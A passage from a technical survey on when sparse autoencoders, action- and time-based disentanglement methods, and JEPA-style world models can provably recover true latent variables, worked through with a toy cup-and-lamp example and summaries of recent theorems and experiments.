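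For inputs of length one and k = 40, the formal statement requires a reconstruction error below 0.7% of the input's length, even if the atoms are perfectly perpendicular. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on a language model had typical errors of around 40%. The theorem therefore describes SAEs with nearly perfect reconstruction, and can't yet guarantee uniqueness for a real one. Two SAEs that meet all four conditions will agree with each other, but Nelson and colleagues are explicit that this doesn't establish a match with whatever generated the data.

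### Assuming that true features exist and are rare

Other theorists assume a set of true features and ask whether an SAE finds them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the features are independent, that each is zero with probability S, and that the activations are a linear mixture of them. It also assumes that the SAE's encoder is the transpose of its decoder. It shows that the true directions minimise the reconstruction error for certain regular arrangements of the feature directions, although the codes can be wrong even then.

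In one example, three directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, and the true weights are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE's code is (0.3, 0, 0), which reflects two separate problems. First, the three directions add up to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every weight leaves the activation unchanged, and no method could tell (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) from (0.4, 0.2, 0). Second, the SAE's one-step encoder also misses (0.4, 0.2, 0), which is an exact code with only two atoms.

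As S approaches 1, both problems disappear, because nearly every input that contains any feature contains just one. The true features are then an optimal solution if no two feature directions have a positive dot product, and the only optimal solution if the SAE also has exactly as many atoms as there are features. S must be very close to 1 for this to hold. Even if each of 1,000 features is absent 99% of the time, about ten are still present at once.

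In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) make similar assumptions but allow extra atoms, and the dictionary is no longer unique. Suppose a cup and a lamp have perpendicular directions and never appear together, and the SAE has three atoms: u, halfway between the two directions, v, at right angles to u, and −v. The cup activates u and −v, and the lamp activates u and v, each with weight 0.71. The reconstruction is perfect, but no atom represents the cup or the lamp.

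This solution works only because the loss in their theorems is reconstruction error alone. An L1 penalty would give these blends a higher loss than the true features, and a TopK rule with k = 1 would forbid them. Their result is therefore a strong argument against relying on reconstruction, but a weaker one against SAEs that enforce sparsity well.

Training can also get stuck at a wrong dictionary. Suppose one atom responds to both the cup and the lamp and reconstructs each as the average of the two, while a second atom never activates. Adjusting the decoder with the encoder fixed doesn't help, and neither does a small adjustment of the encoder with the decoder fixed, so gradient descent can stall there. Tang and colleagues prove that such traps are common. Restarting inactive atoms can help training escape, and it lowered the loss of an SAE they trained on Llama 3.1 8B.

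In practice, recovery depends heavily on the sparsity rule. Tang and colleagues built a benchmark from 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions, each absent 99% of the time. A TopK SAE recovered 85% of the features, while a ReLU SAE, which used almost 2,800 atoms per input, recovered none. Fixing some atoms to known true directions, which they call feature anchoring, raised the TopK figure to 88%.

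### Optimal dictionaries and feature absorption

These theorems don't apply if the true features aren't sparse or independent, or if no such list of features exists. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) drops these assumptions. For arbitrary data and an L1 penalty, it derives conditions that the dictionary and codes must satisfy if training has found the best ones.

For two atoms at an angle θ, the main condition uses the second atom's weight divided by its average, minus one, so that "off" becomes −1 and an average weight becomes 0. Over the inputs where the first atom is off, the range of this rescaled weight must include −cos θ. Two independent, rarely active features meet this condition at any angle, because each covers its full range while the other is off.

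If the features are instead "dog" and "labrador", "labrador" is off whenever "dog" is off, so the range shrinks to the single value −1. Then cos θ must equal 1, so the two atoms must be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both.

This explains feature absorption, in which a general feature has unexpected gaps. An atom for words starting with S, for example, stays inactive on the word "short" because "short" has its own atom. The L1 penalty favours such gaps because using one atom for a combination incurs a smaller penalty than using two, as with "cup left, lamp bright". The dictionary with the smaller penalty has one atom for labradors and another for all other dogs. Tang and colleagues explain absorption differently. They show that if one atom can respond to every breed, an SAE can also realise a pattern in which one breed has split off, and that training can stall at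 such patterns. Dorrell's account is more troubling for anyone who reads features as variables, because it implies that better training makes absorption more likely.

Dorrell tested his condition on an SAE for the language model GPT-2 small. Among 3,700 features, no pair violated it on the kind of text the SAE was trained on, but some pairs violated it on French text, German text and computer code. Checking the condition can thus reveal that a dictionary no longer suits its data. Passing means only that the dictionary looks optimal for the penalty, and an optimal dictionary may have absorbed half the concepts one was looking for.

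### What one can check on a trained SAE

| Condition | How to check it | Limit of the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low coherence | Compare every pair of atoms | Guarantees only very sparse codes |
| Full restricted isometry | No feasible method in general | Too many combinations of atoms |
| Approximate isometry | Test the combined supports of sampled pairs of inputs | Can miss rare pairs |
| Richness | Look for two inputs that share only the atom in question | Finding none doesn't prove that none exist |
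| Diversity | Estimate in how many directions the weights vary | Exact supports may hardly ever recur |
| Low error | Measure it on new inputs | The theorem needs a bound for almost all inputs, and an average is not enough |
| Dorrell's condition | Compare the activity of pairs of features | Necessary for an optimum, but not sufficient |
| Rare, independent true features | Impossible without the true variables | |

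Nelson and colleagues measure approximate isometry with a score based on the matrix of dot products between the atoms in a combined support. The score is the average squared distance of the matrix's eigenvalues from 1, the value they all have when the atoms are perpendicular. The three atoms at the start of this section have eigenvalues 0, 1 and 2, which gives a score of 0.67. An eigenvalue of 0 means that the atoms are linearly dependent, so the guarantee no longer holds.

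A single zero eigenvalue can go unnoticed in an average. With 80 atoms, the combined size of two 40-atom supports, it adds only about 0.013 to the score, and the scores on real activations were between 0.11 and 0.18. Reporting the smallest eigenvalue for each sampled pair of supports would be more informative, and it takes little compute for a matrix of this size.

### Position and velocity

Position has no natural "off" value, and the velocity of a moving cup is zero only for moments. The sparsity S is therefore close to 0 for both variables, whereas Cui et al. and Tang et al. want it close to 1. Both theories also assume that the variables are independent, which is doubtful for physically linked variables.

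Position violates the conditions of Nelson and colleagues whether or not the SAE allows negative weights. If the SAE allows them and gives position a single atom, that atom is in practically every support, so any two supports share it, and richness fails for every other atom in the dictionary. SAEs usually allow only positive weights. Dorrell shows that a variable active more than half the time then gets two atoms pointing in opposite directions, here one for "right of the middle" and one for "left of the middle". Researchers have found such pairs in real SAEs. The supports now vary, but two opposite atoms are linearly dependent, so the isometry fails if one input uses the first atom and another uses the second.

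The diversity condition fails when a code with k atoms describes fewer than k independent quantities. This may be the normal case for a network that tracks a single pendulum, although Nelson and colleagues regard it as pathological for the models they consider. The pendulum's state consists of an angle and a velocity, so if the activations depend on nothing else, 40 weights can vary only over a two-dimensional surface. The uniqueness guarantee then does not apply, though an SAE could still find the angle and velocity, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

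Contact seems better suited, because a hand touches the cup only some of the time. But the hand must be near the cup to touch it, so contact implies nearness, as "labrador" implies "dog". If the dictionary also has an atom for nearness, that atom will tend to be inactive during contact.

A dictionary may have no atom for a weakly represented variable. Dorrell derives a similar condition under which a dictionary can leave a variable in its reconstruction error. The condition is easier to meet when the penalty λ is larger or the variable contributes less to the activations. Velocity is an obvious candidate for omission because world models often represent it less well than position.

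Finally, even an ideal representation can have more than one optimal sparse dictionary. Suppose the cup swings back and forth on a spring, and the activations contain its position and velocity along perpendicular directions, scaled so that the state moves around the unit circle at constant speed. Four atoms, two for position and two for velocity, reconstruct every state exactly, with an average L1 norm of 4/π, or about 1.27. Rotating all four atoms by the same angle changes neither the reconstruction nor this average, so position and velocity score no better on the SAE's objective than blends of the two. The same is true for any embedding with a rotation-symmetric distribution.

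A larger dictionary makes the problem worse. Dorrell shows that, given enough atoms, an optimal dictionary assigns one to each ray of data. On the circle, every state lies on its own ray, and using a single atom that points at the state reduces the L1 norm from 1.27 to 1. The atoms that minimize the L1 norm therefore represent phases of the swing, such as "passing the middle, moving right", and each mixes position with velocity. A sharp tap would change the cup's velocity without immediately changing its position, but an objective that treats each activation separately doesn't use that difference.

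## What change over time and known actions add

If p and b are independent standard Gaussians, we can't distinguish them from the blends u = (p + b)/√2 and v = (b − p)/√2 using unordered frames. We sometimes can with an ordered video, and more often with a record of actions.

### Time order

Let the cup and the lamp drift independently, with the cup's position persisting longer than the lamp's brightness:

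p′ = 0.9p + noise

b′ = 0.5b + noise

Here p′ and b′ are the values in the next frame, and the Gaussian noise is just large enough to keep both variances at one. The lagged covariance measures how a variable's current value varies with values in the next frame.

| Variable | Covariance with its own next value | Covariance with the other variable's next value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p | 0.9 | 0 |
| b | 0.5 | 0 |
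| u | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| v | 0.7 | −0.2 |

The −0.2 is the average of uv′. The products pb′ and bp′ average to zero, which leaves (0.5 − 0.9)/2. Rotating p and b by an angle φ gives an entry of size 0.2 × |sin 2φ|. This is zero only when φ is a multiple of 90°, and those rotations at most reorder the variables or flip their signs. So looking for variables that don't predict each other recovers p and b.

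If both variables persist at 0.9, the entry is zero for every rotation. Comparing frames further apart doesn't help, because both covariances shrink at the same rate. If the rates are nearly equal, such as 0.90 and 0.88, the entry is at most 0.01, which is hard to distinguish from sampling error in a short video.

Using time order can also lead to the wrong variables if the true ones influence each other. Suppose a weak spring joins two carts, and each cart's next position is 0.7 times its own position plus 0.2 times the other's, plus independent noise of equal size. Apart from the noise, each step then multiplies the sum of the positions by 0.9 and the difference by 0.5, and neither affects the other. A method that searches for variables that evolve independently will choose the sum and the difference, even with unlimited video. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*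 (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version of this example, in which a rotation of the variables removes a dense set of influences between them.

The blends so far have been linear, but Hyvärinen and Morioka showed in 2016 and 2017 that changes over time can also be used to undo nonlinear mixing. In their 2017 method, a network learns to distinguish real pairs of consecutive frames from frames paired at random. If the latent variables evolve independently of each other, and each depends on its own past strongly enough and in a non-Gaussian way, the network recovers each variable up to its own invertible distortion. With Gaussian drift, a linear blend can remain, but the lagged covariance can be used to remove it if the variables' rates differ. The 2016 method instead uses changes in the variables' statistics between segments of a recording, much as in the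 example of the two rooms with different lamps.

Lachapelle and colleagues allow the variables to influence each other, but their general theorem for video without actions requires the next state to depend on more than the current one. It therefore doesn't cover the drifting cup and lamp. They call linear dynamics "too simple" for their theory, yet the lagged covariance separates p and b. The theorem's conditions are sufficient, so a system that violates them may still be identifiable.

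### Push and dim

Now suppose the learner is also told when someone pushes the cup or dims the lamp. Each action changes only one of p and b, but it changes both u and v. The two actions have two non-zero effects on p and b and four on u and v, so choosing the variables with the sparsest effects gives p and b. This works even when p and b are both Gaussian and persist equally long.

Among linear blends of p and b, only p and b themselves, up to order, sign and scale, form a pair in which each action changes just one variable. If push changes only one learned variable, the other can't contain p, and the same holds for dim and b. Both actions are necessary, because push also changes only one variable in the pair (p + b, b).

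Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations*, extend the argument to nonlinear mixing. Their learner sees a scene and the same scene after each of several shifts, without being told which variables each shift changed or by how much. The variables can have any continuous distribution that covers all combinations of values, and they may depend on each other. The encoder f must satisfy

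f(after shift k) = f(before) + c_k

where c_k is the learner's guess for shift k and is the same for every scene.

Because a push must change the code by the same amount wherever the cup starts, the encoder can't stretch one part of the table more than another. If the shifts together reach every direction in the space of latent variables, the code must be an invertible linear function of the true variables plus an offset. Requiring each c_k to have a single non-zero entry then keeps the code from blending those variables, as it did for push and dim.

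An encoder with a ripple that repeats every δ would also pass the test, because each push would move the cup by exactly one full period of the ripple. The theorem assumes that the encoder has no such ripples. In practice, pushes of different lengths should reveal them.

Ahuja and colleagues tested the method on images of two to four balls, where each shift moved one ball along one axis. The learned variables had an average correlation above 0.97 with the true coordinates. In a synthetic test with 20 latent variables, the correlation was 0.99 when the training data included every shift applied to every scene. It fell to between 0.82 and 0.88 when the data included only one random shift per scene, which is closer to recorded video.

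### Actions that change several variables

The result changes if two knobs replace push and dim. The first moves the cup right by δ and brightens the lamp by δ. The second moves the cup left by δ and brightens the lamp by δ. The first knob changes u by √2δ and doesn't change v, while the second changes v by √2δ and doesn't change u. The blends u and v now have two non-zero effects in total, while p and b have four, so the same preference that recovered the cup and the lamp now selects u and v.

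This isn't necessarily a mistake. Actions reveal which quantities someone can change separately with the available controls, and these need not be the physical variables. For example, a tracked vehicle may have one lever for each track, although a physicist would describe its motion by forward speed and turning rate, which are combinations of the two track speeds. The difference matters when the controls change. If someone slides the cup by hand, both of the variables learned from the knobs will change.

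A richer set of joint actions can sometimes separate the variables. Ahuja and colleagues show that if every shift moves both coordinates of one ball, a learner can separate the balls but not the two coordinates of each. Suppose other shifts move the horizontal coordinates of two balls together. If the first group of shifts limits a learned variable to the first ball's coordinates, and the second group limits it to horizontal coordinates, the variable can depend only on the first ball's horizontal coordinate. The learner must know which shifts affect the same block of variables, but it doesn't need to know which variables are in the block. With two balls, the correlation with the true coordinates was 0.71 when the shifts covered only some pairs of coordinates, and 0.86 when they covered every pair.

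Lachapelle and colleagues draw a graph with an arrow from each action or earlier variable to every variable it directly affects. Among the models that fit the data, their method selects the one whose graph has the fewest arrows. If the theorem's conditions hold, the learned variable for a true variable i can also depend on another true variable j only if every action that affects i also affects j.

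In one example, a motor drives a robot near a tree and a ball. The motor directly affects neither the tree nor the ball, so the learned variable for the robot contains only the robot's position. The variables for the tree and the ball may still mix all three positions. If there are instead three actions that each affect a different pair of objects, the set of actions affecting one object is never contained in the set affecting another, so the learner can separate all three positions.

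The effects of an action must also vary enough. The two knobs fail this condition because each always changes p and b in the same proportion, so a single blend can capture a knob's whole effect. No single linear blend could capture it if turning a knob by an angle a moved the cup by a and brightened the lamp by a². But p and b could remain mixed even then if every action affected both of them.

For arrows between variables over time, the theory separates all the variables if each depends on its own past and no two influence each other directly. Position and velocity don't meet this condition when the cup swings on a spring, because the velocity changes the position and the position changes the velocity through the spring's pull. With taps that directly affect only the velocity, the theory would guarantee a learned velocity free of position, but the learned position might still contain some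 velocity. The theory also assumes fresh random noise in every variable at every step, which a deterministic simulator doesn't have.

### On/off interactions

*BISCUIT* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2023) assumes that each variable has two modes of change, depending on whether the agent interacts with it. The learner sees the action but has to infer which variables it affects.

For example, suppose push and dim can occur separately, together or not at all, and both have size δ. The cup's average change is either 0 or δ, which one on/off switch can describe. The average change of u is δ/√2 after a push alone, −δ/√2 after a dim alone, and 0 after both or neither, and one switch can't describe these three values.

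Under the theorem, the variables can be recovered up to their order and an invertible distortion of each one if no two variables have switches that always determine each other. This can take as few as ⌊log₂ K⌋ + 2 different actions for K variables, or five for nine variables. The difference between the two modes must also vary in a suitable way, as it might when the effect of a collision depends on how fast the object was already moving. Fixed shifts with constant Gaussian noise, such as push and dim, don't meet this second condition, even though the switches rule out u and v in the two-variable example.

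Lippe and colleagues tested their method on a simulated three-fingered robot handling a cube. The method's average R², the share of variance in the true variables that the matching learned variables explain, was 0.97, compared with 0.28–0.32 for three earlier methods. But the researchers scored the cube's position, rotation and velocity as one variable, because the robot's touch affects all three together. The result therefore shows that the method can separate the cube from variables such as fingertip colours, but not whether it can separate position from velocity. In a simulated kitchen, the average R² was 0.96, but an egg and a plate remained partly mixed. The researchers suggest that this is because the two can't overlap and the agent can pick up only one at a time.

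### Interventions with side effects

Sparse effects are harder to recognise when one change causes others. For example, a robot arm may press a button that turns on a light, which then switches on other lights. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) proves that a learner can still recover the variables from pairs of images taken before and after an unlabelled intervention.

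The variables may cause one another in any pattern without loops. Each intervention gives at most one variable a new random value that does not depend on its usual causes, and the change spreads to whatever that variable affects. All other sources of randomness keep the values they had in the first image. If the variables are real numbers and each is sometimes the target of an intervention, the learner recovers the causal graph, and it recovers the variables up to their order and a smooth distortion of each.

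The proof first shows that each true intervention must correspond to one in the learned model, because changes to different variables place the before-and-after pairs on different thin surfaces in the space of all pairs. An intervention gives its target variable a new value that is independent of the old state, and the corresponding learned value must be independent too. When each variable is a single real number, the learned variable can therefore depend only on the target.

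The last step can fail for a two-dimensional variable, such as a position on the table. A model could rotate the new position by an angle that depends on the lamp. If the new positions have a circular distribution, the rotated position would still be independent of the old state.

With a simulated robot arm and a circuit of lights, the method scored 0.97 on a disentanglement scale that runs from 0 to 1, and the three comparison methods scored 0.34–0.39. It worked reliably only when the lights had continuous brightness. It had difficulty when they were simply on or off, which is a serious limitation for anyone hoping to apply the theorem to a board game, where states are also discrete. On other synthetic data, its performance declined beyond about ten variables. Brehmer and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary video is unlikely to contain exact pairs of this kind, and call the setting "currently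 far from practical".

### Known rules and symmetries

How much ambiguity would remain if the learner knew the transition rule exactly? Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2021), in *Properties from Mechanisms*, give a complete answer for deterministic rules and perfect reconstruction. Let m be the rule that takes the true state s to the next state, and let the learned state be a(s) for some invertible map a. The data allow a exactly when

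a(m(s)) = m(a(s))

Changing variables and then applying the rule must give the same result as applying the rule and then changing variables. A change of variables with this property is called an equivariance, or symmetry, of the rule. If several rules are known, only symmetries shared by all of them remain possible.

The drifting cup and lamp illustrate this if we ignore the noise. If m multiplies both p and b by 0.9, every rotation satisfies the equation. If m multiplies them by 0.9 and 0.5, the only rotations and reflections that satisfy it are sign flips. If m leaves every state unchanged, every invertible map satisfies it, so the rule doesn't help identify the variables.

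Knowing the rule exactly even solves the problem with the two knobs. Someone who knows that the first knob adds δ to both variables can reject u and v, because the knob adds √2δ to one of them and nothing to the other. But someone who knows the rule this exactly already knows much of what the learner was supposed to discover. A learner who knows only a family of possible rules faces a further ambiguity, which Ahuja and colleagues call imitation. A change of variables can make one rule look like another, just as the sum and difference of the two carts behave like two unconnected objects.

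Higgins and colleagues made transformations the basis of a definition in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018). They start from a group G, a set of reversible transformations of the world that one can combine, such as moving an object and changing its colour. Suppose G splits into independent subgroups G₁, …, Gₙ. A representation f is disentangled with respect to this split if it meets two conditions:

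- Transforming the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then applying a corresponding transformation to the code, or f(g·w) = g·f(w).
- The code splits into parts Z₁, …, Zₙ, and each subgroup Gᵢ changes only Zᵢ.

A part can have several dimensions. For example, a cube's rotations don't split into independent rotations about three axes, because the order of the turns affects the result. The cube's orientation is therefore a single part, and the definition doesn't require separate variables for its angles.

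Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019) argued that learning such a representation requires interaction with the environment. Still frames show which states exist but not which state an action leads to. A table with push and dim can produce the same still frames as a table with the two knobs, although their controls require different representations. The learner needs triples of a frame, an action and the next frame. A log of someone else's actions could supply these triples, so the learner need not act itself.

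The definition does not specify which split to use. If we ignore the edges of the table and allow actions of any size, push and dim together generate every possible shift of p and b, and so do the two knobs. The two pairs split the same group differently, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either split.

The theorems need different data and leave different variables mixed:

| Approach | Data | Main conditions | What may stay mixed |
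| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temporal nonlinear ICA | Ordered frames | Variables evolve independently, with non-Gaussian dependence on their own past | Nothing if the conditions hold |
| Sparse perturbations, Ahuja and colleagues | Scenes before and after fixed shifts | Shifts reach every latent direction, and the number of variables is known | Variables that always shift together |
| Paired interventions, Brehmer and colleagues | Image pairs with all other randomness preserved | Real-valued variables, each of which is sometimes the only target | Nothing if the conditions hold |
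| Mechanism sparsity, Lachapelle and colleagues | Ordered frames, actions or both | Few direct influences, fresh noise and sufficiently varied effects | Variables that the graph doesn't distinguish |
| Binary interactions, Lippe and colleagues | Ordered frames and actions | Two modes per variable and distinct patterns of interaction | Variables that the agent always affects together |
| Known mechanisms, Ahuja and colleagues | Ordered frames and the exact rules | Perfect reconstruction | Whatever the rules' shared symmetries mix |

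Even when the variables are fully separated, they may be recovered in a different order and on different scales, and most of the theorems also allow a separate invertible distortion of each variable.

### An ordinary SAE gets neither

An ordinary SAE's loss is a sum of reconstruction errors and sparsity penalties for single activations, so shuffling the data doesn't change which dictionary is best. Shuffling would, however, destroy the lagged covariances that separate the cup from the lamp. In the terms of *Properties from Mechanisms*, a standard autoencoder corresponds to the rule that leaves every state unchanged, which puts no constraint on the encoder. An SAE is constrained only by its linear decoder and its sparsity rule.

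The activations can still contain information about time and actions. A network that reads a video may compute the cup's velocity, and an SAE may then learn an atom for it. But the SAE's training doesn't favour atoms that respond separately to push and dim. When p and b are evenly spread, the L1 penalty is lower for u and v than for p and b. Recording more pushes wouldn't change this unless the loss compared the activations before and after each push. Some SAEs with temporal terms make a similar comparison between successive activations.

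The two kinds of sparsity can also favour different variables. SAE training favours codes with few active atoms in each state, while the methods in this section favour sets of variables in which each action changes only a few. The cup's position suits an SAE poorly because it has no natural "off" value, but it suits an action-based method well because push changes it without changing the lamp.

Actions can still help to test an SAE after training. A researcher can record the activations before and after a push and list the atoms whose weights changed. Counting these atoms could be misleading, because if separate atoms represent the left, middle and right of the table, a push changes at least two of them, even though all of them track the cup's position and none tracks the lamp.

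## What predictive world models can be proved to recover

The encoder of a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) turns each frame of a changing scene into an embedding, a list of numbers. Training favours embeddings that make the next frame's embedding easy to predict. Because a JEPA doesn't have to reconstruct the frame, it can ignore details that a pixel-predicting model must account for, such as leaves moving in the background. But it also has no decoder to tie the individual numbers in the embedding to anything in the frame.

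Perfect prediction does not determine a model's embeddings. If an encoder gives every frame the same embedding, its embeddings can be predicted perfectly but contain no information about the frames, a failure known as collapse. *Social-JEPA* (2026) points out that even without collapse, all the embeddings of an error-free model can be multiplied by any invertible matrix, and the model will still have no error if the predictor is adjusted to match.

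*LeJEPA* (2025) uses two training terms. The first pulls the embeddings of related frames together, so the basic version needs no predictor. The second, SIGReg, prevents collapse by pushing the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian with mean zero and variance one in every direction. It projects a batch of embeddings onto random directions and penalises any projection that doesn't look like a standard Gaussian.

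### Recovery up to a rotation

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* proves what this combination recovers in an idealised world. The state s consists of N independent standard Gaussian variables, which all change between frames by the same rule:

s′ = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) η

Here η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how long the variables persist. An unknown, possibly very nonlinear map turns states into frames without losing information. Let h(s) be the embedding of the frame that s produces. If the embeddings are exactly isotropic Gaussian, the average squared distance between h(s) and h(s′) is at least 2(1 − ρ)N. The average equals this bound only when h(s) = Qs, where Q is a rotation or reflection.

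The proof depends on how quickly different functions of the state lose correlation from one frame to the next. Since the variance is fixed, a smaller distance between successive embeddings means a higher correlation. Any function of a Gaussian state splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, and the part of degree k has a correlation of ρᵏ with its next value. If ρ is 0.9, the correlations of the first three parts are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Any nonlinear part in h therefore increases the distance.

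The Gaussian term could not do this alone, because rotating each state by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin produces a spiral but leaves the distribution exactly Gaussian. Pairs of related frames rule out this spiral.

The theorem's guarantee also depends on the variables being equally persistent. Suppose the cup's position p has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value, and the lamp's brightness b has a correlation of only 0.5. The quadratic function (p² − 1)/√2 has a correlation of 0.81 with its next value, so it is easier to predict than the brightness. If the objective only required uncorrelated variables with variance one, the model would store p and this function of p, and drop the brightness. Requiring the stored variables to be exactly Gaussian rules out that solution, but without equal persistence the theorem doesn't guarantee a linear one.

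In synthetic tests that met the assumptions, with up to 2,048 true variables, a linear readout of the embeddings explained more than 99.9% of the variance in those variables. Results were weaker for a simulated two-joint arm. When the researchers drew joint angles from the Gaussian process and rendered them as images, the readout explained up to 95% of the variance in the angles. When they used recordings of a trained policy moving the same arm, the true angles linearly explained at most half of the variance in the embedding. The recordings violated several assumptions at once, including Gaussianity and equal persistence, so the test doesn't show which violation was responsible.

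The paper considers worlds with independent variables, additive noise and unchanging statistics, and within this class the guarantee holds only for Gaussian variables. The class excludes angles, which wrap around. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis et al., 2026) extends the theorem to curved spaces such as spheres and tori, provided that the training target has the same shape as the true state space. The only remaining ambiguity is then the symmetries of that space.

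This is a large improvement for two joints that turn freely. The possible pairs of angles form a torus, which the designer can embed in four dimensions using two circles of equal size, one for each angle. The only rotations and reflections that preserve this torus turn or flip each circle separately, or swap the two, so they cannot mix the angles. But the designer has to know in advance that the state is a pair of angles.

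*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* also proves that planning in the rotated state gives the same actions at the same cost if rotation doesn't change the cost function. Distance to a goal state meets this condition, but a penalty for changing the lamp while moving the cup doesn't, because it applies to one particular variable.

### The consequence for sparse autoencoders

If a world model reaches this ideal, an SAE trained on its embeddings x cannot identify which directions belong to the cup and the lamp. This is not part of the theorem, but it can be inferred from it with a short derivation.

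Take an SAE with dictionary D and code z = σ(Wx), leaving out the offset for simplicity. Choose any rotation R, and build a second SAE with dictionary RD and encoder matrix WRᵀ. For the rotated embedding Rx, the second SAE computes

σ(WRᵀRx) = σ(Wx)

which is the first SAE's code for x. Its reconstruction error is also the same, since ‖Rx − RDz‖ = ‖x − Dz‖. The sparsity penalty depends only on the code, and the atoms keep their lengths. The second SAE therefore does exactly as well on Rx as the first does on x. But x and Rx have the same distribution if x is isotropic Gaussian, so the two SAEs have the same expected loss on the original embeddings.

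The cup swinging on its spring was an example of such a tie under the L1 penalty. A TopK rule doesn't break the tie either, because the argument holds for any sparsity rule that depends only on the code.

A finite sample is never perfectly symmetrical, so it may still favour one orientation in practice. Several training runs on the same sample might then agree on that orientation. A fresh sample could favour a different one, so agreement between runs would be no evidence that the atoms match the world's true variables.

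The same limit applies to any method that uses only the distribution of the embeddings. Zheng and colleagues tried three standard methods for choosing axes (PCA, Varimax and FastICA) on representations of this kind. All three left the variables nearly as mixed as before.

A few labels would be enough to find the rotation. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that if two encoders of the same world produce k-dimensional embeddings that differ only by a rotation, k paired examples determine that rotation, provided their embeddings span the space. In a simulator, the true state can replace one encoder's embedding, so k labelled frames would suffice in the ideal case.

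However, trained encoders don't reach the ideal. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) show that SIGReg enforces its target only weakly. They constructed batches of 256 embeddings that filled 32 of 64 dimensions, and SIGReg's statistical test accepted 90% of them as isotropic Gaussian. They also found that ambiguous images get shorter embeddings, because shortening them reduces the distance between views of the same image. In an isotropic Gaussian, length and direction would be independent.

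The exact argument therefore doesn't apply to these encoders, and an SAE can use some asymmetry, but that asymmetry need not align with the true variables. For instance, it might reflect how ambiguous an image looks rather than where the cup is. The argument also doesn't cover earlier layers of the encoder, where nothing directly pushes the activations towards a Gaussian.

*Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) removes the rotational symmetry by replacing the Gaussian target with a sparse, non-negative distribution. Rotating this distribution changes it, so it has preferred axes, but these may not match the world's true variables.

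### Using what each variable affects

The L1 penalty on a decoder's Jacobian can separate variables because blends affect more pixels than the true variables do. Zheng and colleagues use the same difference in DSReg, but without a decoder. They use the term "footprint" for the set of observed quantities that a variable affects.

Suppose the cup's position p affects 100 pixels and the lamp's brightness b affects all 1,000 pixels in the frame, for a total of 1,100 dependencies. The blends u and v each affect all 1,000 pixels, for a total of 2,000. DSReg searches for the rotation with the fewest dependencies, so it returns p and b, up to order and sign.

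The theorem assumes that the embedding is already correct up to a rotation and that no two variables have the same footprint. Footprints may overlap, and one may contain another, as in this example. Earlier results of this kind did not allow that.

A further condition applies to each pixel's derivatives with respect to all the variables that affect it. No weighted sum of these derivatives, with fixed weights that aren't all zero, may equal zero in every state.

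This condition fails in a case that matters for world models, where each observation consists of two successive frames. The cup is at p in the first frame and at p + w in the second, where w is its velocity. Suppose p and w both have variance one. Every pixel in the second frame depends only on the sum p + w, so its derivatives with respect to p and w are equal and their difference is always zero.

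If we count whole frames instead of pixels, position affects both frames and velocity affects only the second, for a total of three dependencies. The rotated blends (p + w)/√2 and (w − p)/√2 also have three, because the second frame depends only on the first blend and the first frame depends on both. DSReg's criterion therefore gives no reason to prefer position and velocity to the blends, even though position and velocity affect different sets of frames.

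In practice, DSReg works on a frozen encoder. It picks a set of embeddings, uses each one's nearest neighbours to estimate how the pixels vary with the embedding, and looks for the rotation that makes these estimates sparsest. It measures sparsity by the L1 norm instead of the count in the theorem. The two measures can disagree in principle, but both worked well on Zheng and colleagues' benchmarks.

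DSReg recovered the variables almost perfectly in synthetic worlds with nested footprints. When Zheng and colleagues gave two variables identical footprints, DSReg could no longer separate them but still found the plane they span. On encoders trained on rendered images, the method did as well as a rotation fitted to the true labels. Its results were weaker on a data set of simple shapes, where the encoder had only partly recovered the state. Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a physical robot.

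DSReg produces a rotated embedding rather than a sparse dictionary, and each variable in the embedding is non-zero almost all the time. If the embedding is isotropic Gaussian, training an SAE on it would lead to the same tie as before, because rotating an isotropic Gaussian doesn't change its distribution.

### Using actions that change the noise

Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, use recorded actions to separate the variables. They assume that each variable's next value depends on the previous state and the action through a separate mechanism with independent noise. Their model, A-JEPA, has the same structure and learns to predict the next embedding while keeping different states apart.

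For d variables, their theorem requires 2d + 1 suitably varied actions. Let qᵢ be the log-density of variable i's next value, given the previous state and the action. Each action has a list containing the first derivatives of q₁ to q_d with respect to those next values, followed by the second derivatives. Subtracting one reference action's list from the other 2d lists must give the columns of an invertible matrix. Each learned variable is then an invertible function of exactly one true variable. The state need not be Gaussian.

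Gaussian noise makes the condition easy to examine. If variable i has mean fᵢ and variance σᵢ² after an action, the two derivatives are

∂qᵢ/∂sᵢ′ = −(sᵢ′ − fᵢ)/σᵢ²

∂²qᵢ/∂sᵢ′² = −1/σᵢ²

If actions shift the means but never change the noise, the second derivative is the same for every action, so subtracting the reference leaves zero. Half of the matrix's rows are then zero, and adding more actions cannot make it invertible. With two variables, for example, five actions (pushes and dims of different sizes) give four columns of the form (Δf₁/σ₁², Δf₂/σ₂², 0, 0), where Δ is the difference from the reference action.

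Changing only the noise doesn't meet the condition either:

| What the actions change | Entry from the first derivative | Entry from the second derivative | Highest possible rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Means only | Δfᵢ/σᵢ² | 0 | d |
| Noise only | −(sᵢ′ − fᵢ) Δ(1/σᵢ²) | −Δ(1/σᵢ²) | d |
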